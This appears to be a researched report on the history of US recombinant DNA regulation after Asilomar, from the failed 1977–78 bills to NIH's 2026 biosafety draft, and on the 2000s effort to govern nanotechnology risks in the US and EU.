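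Rogers and Staggers tried again in 1978 with a simpler bill. It would have applied the Guidelines to everyone for two years, with a civil fine of $5,000, while a commission studied the longer term. Fredrickson personally endorsed it as "the most promising solution yet proposed" for national standards. The bill got through committee in the House, but Senate aides told Chira that the legislation could not pass without some form of preemption, which Kennedy opposed. Kennedy and Senator Adlai Stevenson III asked the administration to consider using section 361 after all, but government lawyers had already advised against it. Congress never passed the bill.

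### Lobbying or evidence?

It is hard to tell whether the bills failed because scientists lobbied against them or because the danger turned out to be smaller than people had feared. The lobbying and the evidence of lower risk came in the same few months, and the lobbyists used that evidence.

There was real evidence that the research was less dangerous than feared. In June 1977 some 50 participants met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review the evidence on *E. coli* K-12. They agreed unanimously that researchers could not turn it into an epidemic germ by inserting DNA, which had been the most frightening possibility. Tests on human volunteers also supported the view that the strain could not establish itself outside the laboratory. Several of the experts who had raised the alarm changed their minds, which made it hard for politicians to stay worried. *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a Reason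 article strongly opposed to regulation, reports that Curtiss responded to the 1974 letter with a 16-page memorandum asking for tighter restrictions, then sent the NIH the case for looser ones in April 1977.

But many people drew a broader conclusion than the finding supported, since it covered only the risk of an epidemic from one strain of one bacterium. Jonathan King objected that the NIH had no programme for measuring how dangerous the experiments were. The preface to Fredrickson's own memoir partly supports this objection, as it describes how the Asilomar restrictions made it harder to find out what the risks were. Specialists in infectious disease had also known much of the evidence all along, but the molecular biologists had not asked them.

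The historian Susan Wright doubts that policy simply followed the facts. Her *Molecular Politics* compares Britain and the United States and treats regulation as the outcome of a struggle among interest groups, including corporations and scientists, while much scientific uncertainty remained throughout. Some of the record supports her. Lederberg warned at Asilomar, two years before Falmouth, that the scientists' recommendations might turn into legislation. Harvard's demand for preemption did not depend on how dangerous the research was. The signatures may also overstate how far scientists agreed. The *Crimson* reported that junior faculty at Harvard risked their careers if they objected to senior colleagues' research, and quoted the biologist Ursula Goodenough, who had dropped out of the debate because she felt "very pressured".

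In his history of the Guidelines, Fredrickson mentions the scientists' "strong appeals to the Congress" immediately before he reports that legislators lost their enthusiasm. He does so even though he had good reason to prefer an explanation based on evidence, which would make both the scientists and the NIH look good. Zimmerman instead blames the 1977 bills, which contained so much administrative detail that they attracted many amendments and may have stopped through "sheer inertia".

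The evidence probably explains why Congress stopped feeling any urgency, but it cannot explain the whole failure. Months after Falmouth, the leaders of the House committee, the White House and Fredrickson still wanted a law of some kind, but they could not get agreement on preemption. The scientists' lobbying did the most damage on this issue, partly unintentionally. Those who signed the Gordon Conference letters wanted to stop the legislation, but Friends of DNA wanted a law that would protect universities from city councils. By insisting on preemption, they helped to make a compromise with Kennedy and the environmental groups impossible.

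Congress also lost little by not acting, because the Guidelines already covered most of the work. Fredrickson had told the Academy's forum that federal agencies were probably responsible for at least 90 percent of the research in the country. Researchers who broke the rules could lose their grants, which for most of them was a more serious threat than a fine of $5,000. A law would have extended the rules to the remaining tenth or so, most of it in industry, where commercial work was only beginning.

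## How long did the recombinant DNA rules last?

The strict version of the NIH Guidelines lasted about five years. NIH issued it in June 1976, began to loosen it in December 1978, and by July 1981 had exempted the most common kind of experiment. But the Guidelines are still in force as of December 2026. They have outlasted the committee that wrote them, and NIH has now drafted a replacement that would cover more kinds of laboratory hazard.

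### How the rules got looser

The second edition of the Guidelines, which took effect on 22 December 1978, finally included a procedure for changing them. NIH had to publish a proposed change at least 30 days before a RAC meeting, the committee discussed it in open session, and the NIH director decided. A week later NIH added fourteen members to the RAC, six of whom were not biologists. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, lists the main revisions that followed, which mostly made the rules less strict.

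In January 1980 NIH lowered the containment requirements for some experiments with *E. coli* K-12. Many researchers who used it could notify a committee at their own institution instead of sending the details to NIH. NIH reduced requirements further in November. In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 and a few other host organisms from the Guidelines.

About 80 percent of all recombinant DNA studies used K-12, according to Johnson, so the exemption probably covered about that share of experiments, though nobody seems to have counted them directly. The San Francisco laboratory that broke the Guidelines in 1977 could probably have copied its rat insulin gene in late 1981 without breaking them.

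Representatives of the local committees requested this exemption. They knew the experiments well, but they also had an interest in the exemption because they had to do the paperwork. The safety record still supported their request. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, which traces the history of NIH's reviews, says laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe by 1982.

### A condition of funding

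In April 1981 David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, two biologists on the winning side of this argument, proposed going further and turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. Baltimore had signed the 1974 letter asking for the pause. A working group chaired by Susan Gottesman disagreed, and she put forward a rival text that kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The RAC chose her version in February 1982 by 17 votes to 3. It had given up most of the content of the rules but kept the means of enforcing them, which later proved useful.

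The Guidelines were still enforced through the power to withhold grants, and *Innovation in biosafety oversight* explains that this power reaches well beyond the funded project. If one professor at a university has a federal grant for recombinant DNA work, a colleague there who does similar work for a drug company must also follow the Guidelines, or the university could lose its funding.

NIH could rewrite the rules often without making them less binding, because researchers who wanted its grants had to follow whichever version was current. It reissued the rules in full in January 1980, November 1980, July 1981 and April 1982, with smaller changes in between. Each revision required a notice, a public meeting and the director's approval, but not a vote in Congress.

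Most companies without federal money complied anyway, Johnson reports. One likely reason is that a company caught ignoring the rules would have strengthened the case for a law. In January 1980, Senator Stevenson introduced another bill, which would have required laboratories without federal funding to report their genetic engineering to the government, but Congress took no action on it. The rules were also getting cheaper to follow every year. So voluntary compliance worked, but it never faced a hard test, such as a strict rule that kept a company from selling a profitable product.

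### Gene therapy and the end of the RAC

By 1982 the RAC was running out of work. That year a presidential commission on medical ethics published *Splicing Life*, a report on the genetic engineering of human beings, which suggested that the RAC might review plans to transfer DNA into patients. The RAC agreed to help respond to the report, and by 1984 it had a working group on human gene therapy. It had not been set up for this, but it already existed, met in public, and had members who were not biologists.

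The RAC approved its first human study in 1988, according to the timeline in the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014). The researchers only wanted to use a gene as a marker, but their reluctance to provide safety information still led to a dispute. In 1990 researchers began the first approved gene transfer study on a child with an inherited immune disorder.

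The committee competed for authority over gene therapy with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines. The FDA had decided in 1984 to regulate gene therapy products, and it had statutory authority to do so. In 1995 the FDA and NIH agreed that the FDA would take over the review of trials and that they would jointly choose which trials the committee should discuss in public. NIH's director proposed abolishing the committee in 1996, and although it survived, from 1997 it could only advise.

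In 1999 a trial participant, Jesse Gelsinger, died, and investigators found several failures of oversight. NIH did not restore the RAC's veto, but in 2000 it moved the committee's review ahead of the local reviews so that its advice would come early enough to be used. In later years the RAC received 50 to 100 trial plans annually and discussed about a fifth of them in public, according to a news article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

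An Institute of Medicine committee prompted the next reduction in 2013, when it concluded that most gene therapy was no longer new enough to need special public review. NIH accepted this in 2016, and afterwards only about 1 percent of trials went to the RAC, according to *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* (Finch and Gostin, 2026). Gostin chaired the 2013 committee, so the paper partly describes the results of his own advice. In 2019 NIH stopped sending trials to the RAC. NIH's *Notice of Charter Renewal* (2019) records that the committee's charter continued that June under a new name, the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC).

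In Peters and Hogwood's terms, this was a succession. The new committee wrote reports on emerging biotechnologies instead of examining individual trials. At least one report had a practical effect. After the committee studied gene drives (genetic elements that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows), NIH (2024) amended the Guidelines to set minimum containment for laboratory research on them.

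In May 2025 the members learned by email that NIH was closing the committee. It met for the last time on 29 September, when it presented a plan for involving the public in research. The NIH director's praise for the plan confused the members, according to a STAT report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. The closure probably had little to do with biotechnology, since the health department ended 75 of its 273 advisory committees that year, 49 of them at NIH. Those counts come from Abrams (2026), *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, a report for the campaign group Public Citizen that is very hostile to the cuts.

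The committee may still exist in law. In August 2026, NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* page still listed its members and a two-year charter filed five days before the supposedly final meeting. The charter puts the cost at about $208,000 a year, plus less than one full-time job. Without meetings, though, the committee is no longer a working body, so the line that began with the RAC in 1974 lasted 51 years.

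### Local committees and Cambridge

The first Guidelines also required each funded institution to set up a biosafety committee, and these committees are the Guidelines' most active legacy today. Each needs at least five members, including two from outside the institution who represent the local community. NIH gave the committees more responsibility as it loosened the central rules. Most now also review research that the Guidelines don't cover, such as work with naturally occurring deadly pathogens, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Institutions added this work without any order from NIH.

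The federal programme that controls the most dangerous pathogens and toxins also uses the Guidelines as a reference, according to a specialist quoted in *National Institute of Health Launches Biosafety Modernization Initiative*, an article from the Association of Public Health Laboratories. Unlike the Guidelines, that programme is backed by a statute.

Enama, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *Update on policy change proposal to end Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) review*, complained that local biosafety committees had carried out more than 100 reviews of one research centre's experimental HIV vaccines in ten years. Reviews of another family of vaccines continued after more than 20 years of use in people had shown no risk to the public. Most of these critics worked at the centre or at the institute that funded it, and they wanted fewer reviews, but it is hard to see what the later reviews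 added.

The committees also created a profession with an interest in keeping them. When NIH began rethinking the system, ABSA International (2026), an association of biosafety professionals, asked it to remove duplicate and inconsistent requirements and consolidate the rest. The association did not ask NIH to end biosafety oversight. Patashnik's argument that a lasting reform needs defenders fits this case well.

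Some towns kept their own rules. Cambridge still has its recombinant DNA ordinance, which applies to companies as well as universities and so closes the gap that Congress left, at least within the city. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. The professors who expected local regulation to drive research away were wrong about Cambridge, though this does not prove that the ordinance helped.

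### Products under older laws

By the early 1980s, companies wanted to sell insulin made by bacteria and release modified organisms outdoors. Grant conditions were poorly suited to regulating these companies, because a company selling a product may not need a grant.

In June 1986, the Reagan administration issued the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, a White House policy statement that divided the products of genetic engineering among agencies under their existing legal powers. The FDA would regulate foods and medicines, the Department of Agriculture would regulate organisms that might harm plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency would regulate pesticides and certain microbes. The administration reasoned that a product's risks depend on what it is and how people use it, so a drug made by modified bacteria should go through the same agency as any other drug.

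The division still holds, with updates, and has affected industry more than the Guidelines have. It is only partly a legacy of the 1970s surge. The alarm had left agencies with experts and a habit of coordinating, but the immediate cause of the division was a new industry that wanted to know whose permission it needed. The framework also did little about research that had not yet led to a product, and there is still no general federal regulation of that research.

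### The replacement drafted in 2026

NIH launched its Biosafety Modernization Initiative on 9 September 2025 (NIH 2025). After listening sessions in six regions, it published a draft policy on 19 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. The new policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final text, so the old Guidelines will still be in force at the end of 2026.

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to stop treating modified DNA as the main source of hazard in research. The policy would cover naturally occurring germs that cause human disease, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that can cause brain disease), as well as genetically modified cells and organisms. It would no longer cover modified plants. One or a few members of a local committee could approve low-risk work without a full meeting. Institutions would have to post their accident reports online.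 NIH's comparison of the two sets of rules (2026) notes that people can currently get the reports NIH receives through freedom of information requests.

Compliance would remain a legal condition of NIH funding, and any institution that received such funding would have to apply the policy to all its relevant research. NIH also asked for ideas on encouraging voluntary compliance by institutions it doesn't fund. Fredrickson faced the same gap in coverage in 1977, and it remains after fifty years of revisions.

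The White House used funding in the same way in July 2026, when it barred federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research. Under the policy, described in Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), researchers and institutions must attest that their projects fall outside the ban, and a single new board will review borderline work for every federal agency. Agencies had 120 days to publish guidance, though in 2025 NIH had already paused the research it considered suspect. The policy is much stricter than anything left in the Guidelines, but it came from recent arguments about pathogens and took mainly its use of funding from the 1970s rules.

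### Ethics, ownership and misuse

Critics often say the scientists at Asilomar reduced a large public question to the technical problem of keeping organisms inside a laboratory. They left out whether anyone should alter human beings, who would own the results, and what an army might do with them. This criticism is largely right about the 1970s.

The scientists had a reason for keeping the question narrow. A committee can decide which experiments need an airlock, but it would have struggled to write a containment rule for some of the wider fears about the research. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debates in Germany and the United States, quotes a 1975 *New York Times* report that linked the research to "armies of obedient slaves".

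The failure to consider ownership is harder to excuse, because economic self-interest was there from the start. Boyer and Cohen both signed the 1974 letter, and Stanford applied for a patent on their method that November, while the pause was in force. The patent eventually earned $250 million. Yet Paul Berg later argued, in a remark reprinted in *The Biorisk Question*, an essay by the biotechnology company Asimov, that an Asilomar-style meeting would fail today because new technologies are so often "entwined with economic self-interest". In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that inventors could patent living things made in a laboratory, settling a question that the RAC had never been asked to consider.

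The RAC did consider deliberate misuse, but in June 1982 it decided not to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons to the Guidelines, on the grounds that the 1972 international convention already covered it. This was legally correct. A ban in the Guidelines would not have stopped a foreign weapons programme, but it might have given an American researcher a reason to refuse such work, or at least to ask about it.

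The RAC's record on ethics is better than the critics allow, because it spent about three decades discussing gene therapy in public. That makes the loss of its successor, NExTRAC, more serious. Finch and Gostin point out that the FDA can judge whether a treatment is safe and effective but has no authority to weigh questions of value, and local committees have little capacity to do so. They also discuss a critic, Cargill, who argues that the system was already failing before the closure because NExTRAC never took up transplanting animal organs into people. In September 2025, NIH's director promised that public discussion would continue through "alternative avenues" but did not make clear what they were.

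## What became of the 2000s effort to govern nanotechnology risks?

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials whose structures measure roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). A human hair is about 80,000 to 100,000 nanometres wide. At this scale, a familiar substance can become stronger, lighter or more reactive. Companies hoped to use these nanomaterials in products from sunscreen to batteries, while toxicologists wanted to know what the particles would do in people's lungs.

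The United States set up its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and most rich countries followed with programmes of their own. For about a decade, governments paid researchers to develop the technology and, with much less money, to study its risks. Then politicians lost interest. The effort produced almost no laws devoted to nanotechnology, but the clauses it left in several broader laws, mostly European ones, still apply.

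### Grey goo and dust

People worried about nanotechnology for two separate reasons. The older one came from the engineer Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If such machines escaped and kept copying themselves, they might reduce the living world to what Drexler called "gray goo". Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought this fear to a wide audience in April 2000 with his *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were in one respect more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because their products might multiply by themselves and small groups could make them. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research.

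The other worry was about inhaled dust. *Nanotechnology*, a chapter by Hansen, Maynard and colleagues in a European Environment Agency report on neglected warnings, describes experiments on rats from as early as 1990. Particles of titanium dioxide and aluminium oxide 20 to 30 nanometres across inflamed the animals' lungs far more than particles of 250 or 500 nanometres. One possible reason is that smaller particles have more surface for the same weight, and the surface is the part that touches the lung. Cutting a cube into smaller cubes a tenth as wide, for example, increases the total surface tenfold. Some later experiments did not find that smaller particles caused more inflammation.

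Carbon nanotubes, extremely thin cylinders of carbon, worried people because they looked like asbestos fibres. In 2004 researchers reported that several kinds of nanotube caused inflammation and small lumps of immune cells in the lungs of mice. In 2008 another team put nanotubes into the body cavity of mice, using its lining as a stand-in for the lining of the chest, where asbestos causes cancer. Long nanotubes produced the same kind of inflammation as long asbestos fibres, while short nanotubes had no significant effect.

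By about 2004, concern about nanoparticle dust had largely replaced concern about self-replicating machines, or "grey goo". Chemists had attacked Drexler's idea of molecular machines, and his most prominent critic, the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, argued that they could not work. Drexler still thought they could, but he wrote in 2004 that manufacturing would not require them to self-replicate.

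Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act in late 2003, when both fears were still current. The act asked the National Research Council for a one-time study covering self-replicating machines, among other subjects, and made environmental and social questions a continuing part of the federal research programme. It also set aside substantial money for public education and for research into what people thought of nanotechnology, according to *Settling into the midstream* (Bosso, 2016), a review of nearly 90 scholarly papers on the subject.

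The ETC Group, a small Canadian campaign organisation that had fought genetically modified crops, wanted much more. In 2003 it demanded that governments "declare an immediate moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials" (quoted in Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues, *From Bio to Nano*). No government did so, but officials could at least discuss a moratorium on materials that factories were already making, and the proposal turned the argument towards particles.

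In July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, Britain's national academies for science and engineering, published a report commissioned by the government. They saw no prospect of self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future and dealt with the subject in an annex. They also rejected a moratorium, but recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, that factories and laboratories handle them as if they were hazardous, and that manufacturers name them in ingredient lists. The European Union eventually adopted versions of the recommendations on chemical regulation and ingredient lists.

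Officials understandably preferred the second fear, since no agency knew what to do about grey goo, but several had spent decades regulating dust and chemicals. Bosso makes a similar point about the scholars. If nanotechnology was unique, they could only wait and see what happened, so most soon began looking for ways it resembled older technologies.

The narrower question also left out nanotechnology's social and economic effects. The ETC Group had asked for a review of these effects as well as toxicity, but hardly any of the later rules dealt with them. Kearnes and colleagues thought European regulators had gone wrong in the same way over genetically modified crops, by assessing the safety of each crop separately when many people were worried about who would control the food supply.

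### Preparing for a backlash

Many of the experts seem to have feared public rejection of nanotechnology at least as much as harm from the particles. "No nanotechnologist wants the field to go the way of GM foods," Kristen Kulinowski warned fellow technologists in 2004, in an article that Bosso quotes. This fear led to much of the early effort on safety and public engagement. Supporters of that effort hoped that people would accept the products if the risks were dealt with early and openly.

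Much of the public had never heard of nanotechnology. In a survey of about a thousand people in Britain for the 2004 academies' report, only 29 percent said they had heard of it and 19 percent could offer any definition. In the United States, a 2008 survey for the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research project in Washington, found that about half of adults had heard nothing at all about it, although Congress had been funding the field for eight years.

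Nanotechnology was the most elite-driven of the three surges. Its audience was almost entirely scientists, officials, companies and a few campaigners, whereas the recombinant DNA alarm also reached a mayor and a few hundred people at a hearing in Cambridge. In Downs's terms, the general public never entered the stage of alarmed discovery about nanotechnology, so it had no enthusiasm that could later fade.

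### Asking companies nicely

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews new chemicals before anyone manufactures them, but a chemical is new only if its molecular identity is new. Particle size does not change molecular identity, so a company that started making silver as 20-nanometre particles, to kill bacteria in socks or washing machines, did not have to notify the EPA. Hansen and colleagues describe "a classic regulatory paradox": the EPA could demand safety tests on an existing chemical only after showing that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people would be exposed to it, which is difficult without data.

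So the agency asked for volunteers. It held its first public meeting on the idea in June 2005 and started the programme in January 2008, having spent longer designing it than the two years it planned to run it. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2008), the opening notice, described a scheme with two parts. In the basic part, companies would submit what they already knew about their materials, on an optional form. In the "in-depth" part, they would work with the agency to produce new test data.

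To recruit participants, the EPA contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and its staff presented the scheme at over 30 meetings. The EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) records responses from 16 companies and associations by the six-month deadline. By December 2008 the agency had submissions from 29, covering 123 materials, and four companies had agreed to take part in the in-depth programme. The agency wrote that the scheme "can be considered successful", but acknowledged that many of the gaps in safety data it had hoped to fill remained.

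An advisory committee had told the EPA in 2005 to judge its voluntary reporting scheme by how many companies took part and how much useful information they supplied. The scheme failed by that standard. Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009), a press release from an environmental group that wanted compulsory reporting, noted that the submissions covered less than 10 percent of the more than 1,000 nanomaterials the EPA thought were probably in commercial production. A similar British scheme did worse, attracting 13 submissions in two years.

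Neither the EPA's scheme nor the NIH Guidelines needed a new law, but a university that ignored the Guidelines could lose its federal grants. Companies faced no penalty for ignoring the EPA's scheme, and taking part meant filling in forms and handing over information about products they were trying to sell.

The Environmental Defense Fund had also tried working with industry. In 2005 its president, Fred Krupp, and the head of the chemical company DuPont, Chad Holliday, announced a partnership under the slogan "Let's Get Nanotech Right", and in June 2007 the two organizations published the Nano Risk Framework. Its six steps began with describing the material and tracing its life from factory to waste, and ended with deciding what to do and reviewing that decision later. Where data were missing, companies were supposed to assume a reasonable worst case. This was a sensible way to make decisions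 under ignorance, but it was voluntary. A coalition of unions and campaign groups, including the ETC Group, had rejected the draft in April 2007 because they saw it as a substitute for regulation.

In December 2006, the city council of Berkeley, California, amended its hazardous materials law to require any facility making or using manufactured nanoparticles to tell the city in writing what it knew about their toxicity and how it would handle, contain and dispose of them. It was the first such rule in the United States, and almost nobody copied it. Even Cambridge, Massachusetts, which still had its recombinant DNA ordinance, decided against one for nanotechnology after an advisory committee recommended in 2008 that the city gather information and give advice instead.

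Bosso found that by 2010 scholars of nanotechnology policy had largely stopped calling for new statutes and were proposing codes of conduct, certification and other "soft law". He suspects that this was partly resignation. He thought Congress was unlikely to reform the 1976 chemicals law fundamentally without a crisis. Congress amended it in June 2016, the same month his paper appeared, and made it easier for the EPA to order tests, but nanotechnology had little to do with the change. Companies and environmental groups had been fighting over the law for years, and much of the industry had come to want one stronger federal system in place of differing state rules.

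### Amending European laws that were already open

The EU had better opportunities because it was rewriting several large laws during the same years. It started revising its cosmetics rules to simplify them and clarify safety requirements, and members of the European Parliament used the revision to add provisions on nanomaterials. The Cosmetics Regulation of 2009 requires sellers to print "nano" in brackets after the name of each nanoscale ingredient, however small the amount. Companies must also assess the ingredient's safety, and the European Commission must keep a public catalogue of the nanomaterials in cosmetics.

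Rules for nanomaterials in food took longer. In 2011, the European Parliament and the member states' governments failed to agree on a new law on novel foods, mainly because of a dispute over meat and milk from the offspring of cloned animals. Hansen and colleagues treated the failure as a warning about how hard it would be to regulate nanomaterials, which was probably too gloomy. A regulation passed in 2015 requires approval before anyone sells a food that contains a new engineered nanomaterial.

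The most important law was REACH, the EU's general regulation on chemicals, adopted in 2006. Under its principle of "no data, no market", a company must register a substance and supply safety information before selling more than a tonne of it a year. This avoids the American paradox, since the company has to produce the data. But the drafters had not settled whether the nanoscale form of a substance counted as the same substance. The makers of carbon nanotubes disagreed. One group prepared to register nanotubes as a new substance, and another, which included the chemical producers Arkema and Bayer, treated them as ordinary graphite. Under the second reading, safety data on lumps of graphite might have covered the nanotubes.

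Some members of the European Parliament tried to add nanomaterials to REACH at the last minute in 2006. Hansen and colleagues complained that the next relevant revision might not come before 2019. The Commission adopted specific requirements for nanoscale forms in December 2018, and companies had to comply from 1 January 2020, more than 15 years after the British academies had recommended treating nanoparticles as new chemicals.

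Part of the delay came from disagreement over what to regulate. In 2011 the Commission recommended defining a nanomaterial as a material in which at least half of the particles, counted by number, have a dimension between 1 and 100 nanometres. A powder could therefore qualify even if larger particles made up nearly all of its weight. Andrew Maynard, a physicist who was chief science adviser to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies and a co-author of the chapter by Hansen and colleagues, objected that a single definition for every purpose could miss what made a particle dangerous. Hermann Stamm, a Commission scientist, replied that regulators urgently needed a general class of materials to look at, whether or not each one was harmful.

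Both had a point, and the argument continues. The European Commission revised its definition of nanomaterials in 2022, but the European Parliament refused to let it apply the new version to food, according to the OECD's *Developments in Delegations on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials and Advanced Materials* (2026), a collection of national reports. EU laws on different products therefore still use different definitions.

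### Why people stopped talking about it

No disaster happened. The nearest thing to one came in Germany in March 2006, when around a hundred people reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano. The ETC Group repeated its call for a moratorium, but investigators found no nanoparticles in the spray, which the company had apparently named Magic Nano because it sounded modern.

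There was no mass campaign either. The ETC Group was small, and one of the largest American environmental groups had chosen to work with DuPont. In March 2010 the reporter Andrew Schneider published a long series for Aol News claiming that nanoparticles could cause disease and that the government was doing little about it. The federal office that coordinates nanotechnology research quickly responded that the risk was "essentially theoretical" and contrasted it with jobs and economic growth. According to Bosso, the series alarmed the field's promoters but attracted little public notice overall.

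Nanotechnology was also becoming less useful as a category. A sunscreen, a computer chip and a cancer drug can all depend on structures of the same size, but different companies make them, different agencies regulate them, and their dangers have little in common. "A scale of measurement is not a market segment," Harper writes in *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?*, his memoir of the boom. He says the investment bubble burst and the label faded, while the useful parts became ordinary materials, tools and processes. Harper is a consultant who founded a company that sold market research on nanotechnology and co-founded another that made instruments for measuring nanoparticles, so he has an interest in saying that the field succeeded. But Bosso noticed a similar change among scholars, who increasingly asked what a particular material was for. If carbon nanotubes behaved like asbestos, regulators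 could treat them like asbestos, and the word "nano" added little.

People were still using nanomaterials when attention to their risks fell. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies kept an online inventory of consumer products whose makers said they contained nanomaterials. It grew from 212 products in March 2006 to 1,317 in March 2011, more than half of them in health and fitness. The inventory did not record sales volumes or how much nanomaterial each product contained, and regulators mostly lacked this information too. This fits Downs's claim that attention to a problem can fall without the problem improving.

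### What is in force in December 2026

The surviving measures range from binding European law to recommendations that an employer may ignore.

| Measure | Starting date | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EU cosmetics label | July 2013 | Sellers must mark nanoscale ingredients "nano" and assess their safety |
| EU food rules | December 2014 for labels, January 2018 for approvals | Producers must mark engineered nanomaterials on labels and get approval for new ones |
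| EU chemical registration under REACH | January 2020 for nanoscale forms | Companies must describe each nanoscale form, or group of similar forms, and supply safety information on it |
| EPA reporting rule | August 2017 | Companies must report once on nanoscale forms of existing chemicals |
| US recommended workplace limits | 2011 for titanium dioxide, 2013 for carbon nanotubes, 2021 for silver | Employers get a maximum concentration in air, without legal force |
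| International standards | Committee founded in 2005 | Laboratories and companies get common terms and test methods |
| US research programme | First budget in 2001 | Federal agencies fund research, including some on safety |

The EPA followed its failed voluntary scheme with a compulsory rule. *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act* lists what companies must report, including how much nanoscale material they make, how they make it, how people might be exposed to it and any safety data they already have. Companies already making such materials had a year to report. Anyone planning to make a new nanoscale form must normally tell the agency at least 135 days in advance, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. The rule does not require new tests.

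The EPA's compulsory reporting rule has produced surprisingly few notifications. By May 2025 the agency had received 90, only one of them in the previous year, according to Nanotechnology Now's *OECD Tour de Table Includes Information on TSCA Developments Regarding Nanomaterials*, a column by a lawyer who advises companies on these rules. The voluntary scheme had collected information on 123 materials in less than a year. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the rule exempts small firms, materials the agency has already reviewed as new chemicals, and materials without novel properties. Even so, compulsory reporting clearly did not give the EPA a complete record of what companies were selling.

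The EPA's power to review new chemicals has been more useful. It comes from a law that Congress passed in 1976, before anyone was worried about nanomaterials, and it provides most of the real control of them in the United States. Carbon nanotubes and some other nanomaterials count as new molecules, so their makers must notify the agency before starting production. The EPA has reviewed almost 300 such notices since 2005. Because it usually lacks the data to judge the risk, it typically allows production on the conditions that workers wear protective equipment, that the company does not release the material into rivers or directly into the air, and that the company sells it only for the uses it has described. Nanotechnology Now's *EPA Issues Final SNUR for Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes (P-22-163)* reported that the agency issued another rule setting such conditions in July 2026, for one type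 of multi-walled carbon nanotube.

European regulators collect companies' registrations of nanomaterials and check that they comply with the rules. The OECD reports that by mid-2025 the European Chemicals Agency was examining registrations of nanoscale titanium dioxide and evaluating zinc oxide. The Commission also planned to revise REACH, partly because companies struggled to decide which nanoscale forms were similar enough to register together.

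Recommended limits can matter even without legal force. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommends a limit for carbon nanotubes of one microgram per cubic metre of air, averaged over eight hours. When a Luxembourg company that makes nanotubes for lithium-ion batteries wanted to know whether recycling would release them, Austrian researchers shredded batteries in a laboratory and measured the air. They found nanofibres, but at workplace concentrations below the American limit. Without that limit, they would have had no way to say whether those concentrations were high. They warned that the measurements still needed to be repeated in real recycling plants.

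Institutions also keep specialists working on the subject. The international standards committee has published 118 standards and is developing 36 more, by Harper's count. Austria started the NanoTrust project in 2007 to monitor research on nanotechnology's risks. The project is now in its seventh round and has funding until 2027. When its long-serving manager retired at the end of 2024, two successors took over. Austria's Nano Information Commission, which has more than 30 members from universities, government and campaign groups, began a new term in 2024. Both bodies are probably little known to the Austrian public, which may help explain why nobody has tried to abolish them.

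Money for safety research is harder to follow. US federal spending on environmental, health and safety research rose from $34.8 million in 2005 to $91.6 million in 2010, when it made up about 5 percent of the nanotechnology research budget. *NNI Publishes Supplement to the President’s FY 2026 Budget Request* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) still lists "responsible development" as one of the five categories in that budget. The administration requested $1.45 billion for the whole programme for 2026 (National Nanotechnology Initiative, *NNI Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget*), down from the more than $2.2 billion that President Biden requested for 2025 (Bergeson & Campbell, *NNCO Releases NNI Supplement to President Biden’s 2025 Budget*). Congress decides what to spend, but a cut of a third would be the largest test so far of whether anyone will defend the safety funding.

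### Success, or a warning ignored?

People who call nanotechnology governance a success usually compare it with that of genetically modified crops in Europe. With nanotechnology, governments paid for safety research early, brought companies and campaigners into the discussion, and tightened the rules gradually. The public did not turn against the technology, and products reached the shops. Maynard has since recommended that people working on AI learn from this experience. Even in their critical chapter, Maynard, Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that nanotechnology was handled better than earlier technologies.

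This argument is weakest on cause and effect. People may have stayed calm because governments handled the risks well, or because most of them had never heard of nanotechnology. The United States offers a rough check, since its regulators did much less than Europe's and Americans were just as calm. Americans had also been fairly relaxed about genetically modified crops, so the comparison does not prove that the European effort was unnecessary, but it does suggest that public calm is poor evidence of good governance.

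Hansen and colleagues instead examined whether governments had acted on the warnings they had. They compared the record with twelve lessons that the European Environment Agency had drawn in 2001 from cases such as asbestos, and judged the worldwide response "patchy at best". Governments had been slow to find out how much nanomaterial companies made, where it went and whether ordinary masks and gloves protected the workers who handled it. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Nanotechnology* (2008) announced an earlier version of the analysis. In that announcement, Hansen added that the same government bodies were often responsible for both promoting and regulating the technology, and Maynard said that "we still have a chance to get it right".

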